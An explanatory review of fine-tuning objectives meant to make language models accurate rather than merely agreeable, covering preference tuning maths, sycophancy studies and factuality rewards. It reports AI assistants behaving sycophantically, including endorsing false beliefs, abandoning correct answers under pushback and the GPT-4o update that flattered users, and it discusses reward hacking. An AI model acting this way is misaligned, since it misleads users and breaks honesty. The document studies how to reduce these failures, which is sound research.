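# Training language models to be accurate and critical, not only agreeable: alternative fine-tuning objectives

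## What standard preference tuning rewards

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant with further training, which usually includes preference tuning, a step that pushes the model towards answers people prefer. Preference tuning made assistants much easier to talk to. Its weakness is that people sometimes prefer answers that are fluent and agreeable but wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed training objectives that replace or supplement human preference with accuracy, honesty or a readiness to disagree.

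### From web text to a chat assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about executive orders, plant breeders and the calendar.

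Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the next-token objective but switch to requests paired with good responses. They compute the loss only on the response, so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later chat models, using about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired contractors.

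Demonstrations give the model answers to copy but don't show which answers are worse. Preference tuning adds this information. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, then used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then used reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers.

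The most notable addition since then is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer by running unit tests on code or comparing a sum with its known result. Developers still use preference scores alongside it, and the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined the two. A program can check a sum far more easily than advice about a fever, so training for advice, explanation and ordinary conversation still relies largely on someone's judgment of which answer is better.

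### Turning comparisons into a reward

It is easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, which is why the raw data are comparisons. The usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for a prompt x:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. If two answers score the same, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Developers fit r by minimising −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the data, where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The scores therefore predict raters' choices. The formula has no term for truth, so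 truth can affect the score only by affecting what raters choose.

The model then trains on this objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The symbol π stands for the model in training, π₀ for a frozen copy of it from the start of this stage, and E for the average over prompts and over answers sampled from π. KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over answers from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x). A larger β means less drift. Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), use β for the inverse, so a larger value there means a stronger push towards reward. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is a rough proxy and is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training finds answers that score well without being useful, a failure known as reward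 hacking.

The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With β at 1, the ideal tuned model also gives A 73% of the time. With β at 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it gives B only about once in 22,000 replies. Tuning can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a majority of raters prefer. The KL penalty limits this effect by keeping the model close to its starting point, but that also holds it to the starting model's errors.

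Three other methods recur in the literature.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs:

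−log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

DPO training widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. As Lambert notes, it can do so while lowering both probabilities. DPO takes little compute, and a researcher who wants a model to learn something other than popularity can easily change the target by changing which answer is labeled as chosen.

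Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one with a reward model or a checking program. It subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Because each answer is compared only with others in its group, a false answer can become more likely when the others are also false and score lower.

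Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. The system generates N answers, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β, since it selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

### Where fluency and agreement come in

All of these methods train the model on raters' judgments, and raters often judge an answer by how it reads. In Anthropic's early data collection, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response. But the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Checking a dosage or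 the date of a treaty takes longer than clicking a link, and a rater who doesn't check has only tone, organisation and apparent completeness to go on.

Even a careful rater may have no correct answer to pick. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer is often only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. The instructions given to raters also affect which answers are rewarded. When truthfulness and helpfulness conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training labels and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

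Preference tuning can also reward agreement with the user. In Anthropic's set-up, the person who wrote the message also chose between the replies, so a reply that contradicted the message contradicted the rater. Lambert lists whether the same person should do both jobs as an open question, given the risk of sycophancy. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment, and Shapira and colleagues count accepting a flawed premise as one form of it. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that raters in existing preference data tended to prefer sycophantic replies.

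The reward model then reduces everything the rater noticed to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that optimisation favours the features that are easiest to learn from that number, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. They argue that replacing human raters with AI judges, now a common practice, does not remove the problem, because the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and stylistic biases.

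Preference tuning does not necessarily make a model less accurate, since raters reward correct answers when they can recognise them. Problems arise when raters can't recognise the correct answer, or when that answer is unwelcome.

### A request with a false premise

Consider a user who writes: "Antibiotics cure the flu, so write me a message persuading my doctor to prescribe some." A virus causes flu, and antibiotics act on bacteria. A model could reply in at least four ways:

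- Fluent agreement: a courteous, well-organised message asking for antibiotics and explaining how quickly they will clear the flu.
- Correction with reasons: an explanation that antibiotics do not work on viruses, with an offer to draft a message that describes the symptoms and asks what would help.
- Vague hedge: a few sentences to the effect that treatments suit different people, opinions vary and a doctor is the best person to ask.
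- Abstention: "I don't know whether antibiotics help with flu."

How an ordinary preference reward ranks these replies depends on who did the rating. A rater who shares the user's belief would see fluent agreement as a good answer to the request and the correction as an obstacle. A rater who knows some medicine would probably choose the correction. The hedge can also score well. Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT hedge on simple questions and suspected that this was partly because of their instruction to reward "epistemic humility." They also saw it go along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, crediting some to experts, before conceding that no hard evidence supported any of them. They suspected that this happened because the training set held few prompts with false premises.

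Abstention probably fares worst, since it neither completes the task nor appears to attempt it. Bai and colleagues give an extreme example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search, and the other is a polished explanation that gets the number of electors wrong. Their preference models scored the polished reply much higher. Researchers wrote both replies, and Bai and colleagues caution that the wrong one was probably unlike anything in the preference models' training data, which may explain its high score.

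### Factuality, honesty, calibration and critical reflection

Alternatives to preference tuning try to reward factuality or honesty, and "accurate" is too loose a word to distinguish them. Factuality means that a response's checkable claims agree with reliable sources. Honesty means that a model asserts only what it internally represents as true, whether or not it is true.

The flu request shows how honesty and factuality differ. Suppose one model picked up from its pre-training text the false idea that antibiotics cure flu, and would say so even if asked neutrally. When it agrees with the user, its answer is false but honest. Suppose a second model internally represents the claim as false but writes the same message because the user seems to want it. That message is dishonest and sycophantic. The first model's error is a failure of competence according to Shapira and colleagues, who classify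 errors that way when they appear even if the user signals no view. A reward for factuality would penalise both models equally, while a reward for honesty would penalise only the second. Similarly, answering "I don't know" is dishonest only if the model has an answer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty and accuracy separately. It uses one prompt to elicit a model's belief and another to elicit a lie, then measures honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) combines the two, defining honesty as models' capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". A model that sincerely states a falsehood meets the first part of that definition and fails the second. One practical reason for combining them is that beliefs are hard to measure.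 Ouyang and colleagues wanted honest models but measured truthfulness because they saw no way to infer what a model believed.

Calibration is the degree to which "probabilities assigned by a model match empirical frequencies" (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025). It is a property of many answers taken together. A model that reports 70% confidence in each of a thousand claims and is right about 700 of them is perfectly calibrated, even though the other 300 are false. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 60% confidence is more accurate than the first model but less well calibrated.

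Critical reflection means examining a claim before accepting it, whether the claim comes from the user or from the model's own draft. It doesn't guarantee any of the other three. A model can examine the antibiotics claim carefully and still get it wrong because it lacks medical knowledge. Critical reflection also isn't necessary for factuality, since a model that agrees with everyone will be factual whenever the user is right.

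Disagreement about what training should reward, beyond or instead of raters' preferences, comes down to five positions:

1. Developers should keep human preferences as the target and remove the part of the reward that pays for agreement.
2. The reward should depend on whether a response's claims check out against sources.
3. Training should reward a model for asserting what it represents as true and for saying how sure it is, even when that means admitting ignorance.
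4. Models should earn reward for the critical work itself, by correcting users who are mistaken and testing their own answers before giving them.
5. No developer should build a single standard of truth into training, because sources conflict, knowledge changes, and whoever sets the standard settles disputed questions for everyone who uses the model.

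## Keeping human preferences and removing their bias towards agreement

The most conservative alternative to ordinary preference tuning keeps human raters' choices as the target and corrects one known fault in them, the extra reward they give to agreement. The choices are worth keeping because they reflect qualities that fact-checking misses. A fact-checker can establish that antibiotics do not act on the flu virus, but raters can also notice whether an explanation would suit a frightened parent, or whether a reply answers the question the user meant to ask.

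This approach lets developers keep their data, reward model and training method, and they only need to add a penalty term or a batch of examples. But it assumes that raters' choices favour agreement, and that developers can separate this bias from everything else raters like. Its value also depends on how much sycophancy comes from preference tuning, and evidence from 2026 suggests that much of it is present before that stage.

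### The 2023 evidence

Much of the later work starts from Anthropic's 2023 study, which tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on four kinds of task. When asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like the text. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most of all for Llama 2. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

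To test whether human preferences were the cause, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's own preference dataset. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these labels predicted the raters' choices on new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

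A further experiment used the preference model behind Claude 2 to compare corrections of 266 common misconceptions with unusually persuasive sycophantic replies, each the best of 4,096 samples. Bare corrections lost 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually won, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also preferred the explained corrections overall, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These results give some support to keeping human preferences, because the preference model distinguished helpful corrections from curt ones, a difference worth rewarding, and failed mainly where the facts were hard to judge.

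Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to give sycophantic feedback and repeat users' mistakes. Best-of-N sampling from a different starting model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy measured. The researchers also tried inserting a request for truthful answers at the top of each conversation before the preference model scored it. With this simple change, the preference model consistently selected less sycophantic replies than the unmodified version did.

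### How a tilt in the reward becomes sycophancy

Those mixed results leave open when a biased reward makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact condition for the idealised case. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that endorse it (A = 1) and those that correct it (A = 0). In the exact solution given earlier, tuning multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β) and then divides it by Z, the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's replies. Write E₀ for an average over the starting model's replies, and p = E₀[A] for the share of them that agree. The tuned model then agrees at the rate E₀[ A · e^(r/β) ] / Z. Subtracting p gives

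change in agreement = Cov₀( A, e^(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights e^(r/β) than correcting ones. Tuning therefore increases agreement exactly when the starting model's high-scoring replies tend to be agreeing ones. Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, with a power of the reply's rank in place of e^(r/β).

Because A has only two values, the covariance simplifies. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies and m₀ its average over correcting ones:

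change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the starting model never agrees or always agrees, so the reward barely increases agreement in a model that almost always rejects the false belief.

When β is large, tuning is gentle and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in agreement is then roughly p(1 − p) · Δ/β, where Δ is the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones. If Δ is positive, gentle tuning raises agreement. Strong tuning can lower it, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few highest scores. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 4. Corrections average 0.2, and at β = 5 tuning raises agreement. At β = 1 the few excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls. Similarly, a few very persuasive sycophantic replies can make strong tuning raise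 agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

The last step links the gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply can create a gap between the two groups. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference within such a pair equals the log-odds of the rater's choice, so Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias as

B = average of log( P / (1 − P) ) over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply

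where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and data are unlimited, B equals Δ. If the fit is imperfect, Δ is still positive as long as B is large compared with the reward model's error on these pairs.

B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the other 10% are so badly wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09 and gentle tuning makes the model less sycophantic. A developer who only counts wins could wrongly expect the tuning to make it more sycophantic.

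Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, and that independent raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models. They did not test this. If it worked, it would be a simple change, since it needs no new training method.

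### The smallest penalty that works

Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, agreement earns a reward of 1.5, correction earns 1.0, and β is 0.5. The weights are e^3, or about 20.1, for agreement and e^2, or about 7.4, for correction. After tuning, the rate of agreement is

0.2 × 20.1 / (0.2 × 20.1 + 0.8 × 7.4) ≈ 0.40

The half-point gap has doubled the rate of agreement. With β at 0.1, the rate would reach 97%. A model that started at 1% agreement would reach only about 2.7% with β at 0.5.

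To prevent the rise, Shapira and colleagues look for a model that agrees no more often than the starting model did and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary tuned model. They prove that exactly one such model exists. Developers would reach it by training on a corrected reward for prompts that contain a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), with λ = max( 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

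In the example, m₁/m₀ is e, so λ is 0.5. Agreement now earns 1.0, the same as correction, and the rate returns to 20%. The reward still reflects everything else raters care about, so a clear correction still scores higher than a muddled one. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical. Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one shared value, which holds agreement down on average.

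The penalty restores the starting model's 20% rate of agreement rather than aiming for zero. It applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, because applying it everywhere would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. Developers therefore need a way to tell when the user is wrong. The method was meant to leave judgment to raters, but it still needs a fact-check at the one point where it overrides them.

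### Testing for the tilt

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from Anthropic's 2023 test set, in versions where the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

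Next they used best-of-N sampling from a different language model to check whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the prompts where it favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The sign test is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30 to 40% figure is less reliable. Shapira and colleagues produced the two groups of replies by instructing the model to support the user in one system prompt and to be accurate in another. The replies may therefore differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one of the prompts, which asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, has no factual answer. The figure also means that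 these reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

The penalty is still theoretical, as Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it. It needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement, which is hard because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse a belief by leaving something out. Training would also reward any agreeing reply that the detector misses.

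### Penalties and synthetic data in practice

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already built a detector of this kind. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic replies from the activations of the reward model. Subtracting the probe's output S from the original reward R gives a new reward:

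new reward = R − λ · S

They set λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across replies to the same prompt. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, using best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. A larger N made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less under the new one.

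This shows that a reward model can contain enough information about sycophancy to penalise it. It doesn't show that the penalty would still work during training, because reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on a probe than selecting among 32 replies does. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and that their method needs access to a reward model's internals, which outsiders rarely have. Testing on poems also avoids the question of whether the user is right. The formula doesn't account for this, so on factual questions the method would depend on the probe having learned to tell sycophancy from warranted agreement.

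A different approach leaves the reward unchanged and adds training examples. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) worked with Google's PaLM models and their instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. To each claim they added an invented user, often with impressive credentials, who agreed or disagreed with it. The right answer depended only on the claim, so the model learned that a user's opinion doesn't indicate whether a claim is true.

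The researchers also removed claims that the model could not already judge correctly without the user's opinion. Training on those claims, they reasoned, would teach the model to guess, because it could not connect them to the right answers. After supervised fine-tuning, which took 20 minutes for the smallest model and six hours for the largest, the models repeated users' opinions on contested questions 4.7 to 10.0% less often. The effect on plain falsehoods was larger. Before fine-tuning, models that rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 tended to accept them when the user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept every false sum, perhaps because its correct answers during filtering had been lucky guesses.

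Unlike a penalty, Wei and colleagues' method needs no detector to judge whether each claim is true, because the truth is known in advance. But its examples all share one artificial format, a multiple-choice question after a short biography, which looks nothing like a conversation where a model flatters a user's business plan. Heavy training on such examples may also teach a model to discount users who are right.

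### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a reward going wrong in a public product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began a full rollback the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

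OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

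OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. The trial was not an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win the same user approval that the trial measured.

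The episode fits quite well with the case for correcting preferences. One reward signal had restrained sycophancy and another had probably encouraged it, so the choice and weighting of signals mattered a great deal. But the episode was not a controlled experiment, since the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment, four days after the rollback began.

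### How much bias there is to remove

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that raters favoured agreement, and not only when users were wrong, so penalising it needs care. They recorded how far each reply in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

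Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. On valid factual claims, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by about 14 points. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends heavily on who is rating, what they are asked and the topic. Even a small difference can matter, because a low β magnifies it. But a single penalty fitted to one dataset could be too weak on some topics and penalise sensible agreement on others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using more representative pools of raters and rebalancing the data so that agreement isn't rewarded most where correction is needed.

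Replacing human raters with AI judges can also leave a bias towards agreement, because the judges' written rules can contain it. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for supervision based on explicit rules or other models, since it need not inherit raters' biases. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, its instructions for "social harmony" were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

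They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO on 20 such qualities, once with instructions that favoured each quality and once with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of cases when the instructions favoured the qualities and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The gap was small but appeared for all 20 qualities, which the researchers had picked as likely to produce one. They also cite evidence that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic.

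Some agreement comes from the prompt rather than from raters or judges. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. A correction that works on prompts without a profile may therefore be insufficient for an assistant that remembers its users.

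### Which training stage makes models sycophantic

Correcting the preference reward makes most sense if preference tuning is the main source of sycophancy, but early findings gave reason to doubt that. Anthropic's researchers noted in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, made the 8-billion-parameter PaLM follow users' opinions 26.0% more often.

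Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, made the most systematic check. They chose three small models whose developers had published a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of training, and ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, and the score here is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The opinion benchmark measures how often a model sides with the user's stated views on philosophy, politics and language research, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and reluctance to challenge the user in replies to requests for advice and other personal messages. All scores in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

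| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
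| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, and the average change over all nine was close to zero. Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions. It came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program to check answers and does not use preferences.

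Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that tracks agreement with the user, confirmed that pushing the model along this direction changed its behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. On average, examples for supervised fine-tuning and for preference tuning activated the direction about equally. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the four datasets that activated the direction most in each model all came from supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because a dataset can activate a direction without causing the behaviour.

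This contradicts Shapira and colleagues less than the title implies. Their theorem predicts that preference tuning increases sycophancy where the reward favours agreement and decreases it where the reward favours correction. They found more prompts of the second kind, so a mixture of rises and falls is to be expected. The factor p(1 − p) also leaves little room for change in a model that already sides with users 92% of the time. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three models, the chosen replies in preference data activate the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones do, which is the kind of bias the theory starts from.

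The two studies do conflict on how much that bias matters. Shapira and colleagues present sycophancy as a failure that often grows in preference tuning, and trace its root cause to preference data. But in these three models, most of the sycophancy was present before preference tuning. A direct test, which neither team ran, would be to measure the mean reward gap for the same checkpoints and check whether it predicts which scores rose.

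Findings from three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters may not hold for other models. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models often wrote the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, and that these larger models had themselves been through preference tuning. Some of the sycophancy that now appears early may therefore come from raters' choices made for other models. That can't easily explain the PaLM result, because Flan-PaLM dates from 2022, before examples written by chat assistants were common. The GPT-4o episode also shows that a change in rewards can still alter a large commercial model within a single update.

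The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. On SycEval the base models scored worst, but supervised fine-tuning did not always improve them. SmolLM3's rate had already fallen to 24.5% during mid-training, an extra stage before supervised fine-tuning, which then raised it to 53.4%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite about base models for a similar behaviour, dropping a stated answer when the user objects. Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, this behaviour was largely absent from base models and present in every checkpoint with later training. The results may differ because base models give unstable answers, and a simple count of switches can't separate instability from deference. Supervised fine-tuning could still be the main cause of the behaviour Yao and colleagues found, since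 it comes before preference tuning.

The main difficulty for a developer who wants to change only the reward is that the minimal penalty is defined relative to the starting model. Even if it worked perfectly on Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions would only fall from 92.0% to 84.8%, the level after supervised fine-tuning. It would do almost nothing for SmolLM3, because preference tuning did not raise any of the three scores for that model.

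In the earlier worked example, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 1.5 would cut agreement with the false belief from 20% to about 3%. Preference tuning can therefore remove sycophancy that it did not cause. Anthropic's researchers argued similarly that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2. But a larger penalty also makes training depend more on the detector, so each of the detector's mistakes does more harm. Yang and colleagues prefer to start earlier, by selecting and adjusting the data for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and Wei and colleagues' synthetic examples show that even a short intervention of that kind can help. The late rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3 suggests that developers also need to measure it again after every later stage, including stages whose rewards are not based on human preferences.

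## Rewarding statements that check out against sources

Developers should penalise agreement only when the user is wrong, so the penalty still requires a fact-check. A more direct approach is to use the fact-check itself as the reward. An automatic checker compares the model's statements with documents such as Wikipedia articles or web pages, and training favours answers whose statements the documents support.

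### Judging statements instead of beliefs

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for governing what AI systems may assert, argues for a standard of truthfulness instead of honesty because outsiders can judge whether a statement is true without knowing what the model believes. A pharmacist, for example, can establish that a model's claim about antibiotics is false without access to the model.

A standard of honesty also has a loophole. Suppose a drug company trains an assistant on material that leaves out a drug's side effects. The assistant may then represent the drug as harmless internally, and it would pass a test of honesty when it told patients the drug was harmless. The claim would fail a test of truthfulness regardless of how the assistant came to make it.

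*Truthful AI* uses the word "lies" for falsehoods that are actively selected for, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. This includes a flattering falsehood that became more common because raters rewarded it. Under the paper's proposed standard, systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A model would not be negligent if it repeated a mistake found in every reference work.

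The training rewards researchers have built since are cruder. Most lower an answer's score for any claim that fails the check, even if the model had no access to the correct information, and they count a claim as true if it agrees with a chosen set of documents.

### Ranking answers by their share of true claims

Training for factuality with DPO requires a way to pick the more accurate answer in each pair. Human fact-checking is too slow to do this at scale, since a professional takes about nine minutes to check one generated biography. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore used an automatic scorer called FActScore in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. GPT-3.5 first splits an answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller model then checks whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim. The answer's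 score, called factual precision, is the share of its claims that the article supports.

The researchers sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about common medical conditions. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, they labeled the higher-scoring one as chosen. Ten biographies make 45 pairs and six answers make 15, so this produced about 13,000 pairs each for the biographies and the medical questions, minus ties, without any human labels.

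Trained this way, Llama-2-7B reached 89.5% precision on biographies of people who were not in the training data, compared with 74.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had tuned on human preferences. The factuality-trained model made fewer false claims per biography (2.0 vs. 6.4) but also fewer true ones (17.1 vs. 19.0). On medical questions, its precision was 78.3%, compared with 63.6% for the chat model, and its answers contained more true claims.

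Tian and colleagues used FActScore for both the reward and the test, so some of the gain could have come from quirks of the scorer. To check this, they paid people to compare answers with Wikipedia. In this human evaluation, factuality training raised the precision of an older model, Llama-1-7B, from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. This is good evidence that the improvement was real, but only for the two kinds of question used in training. The method helped less with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through preference tuning. Its precision rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions.

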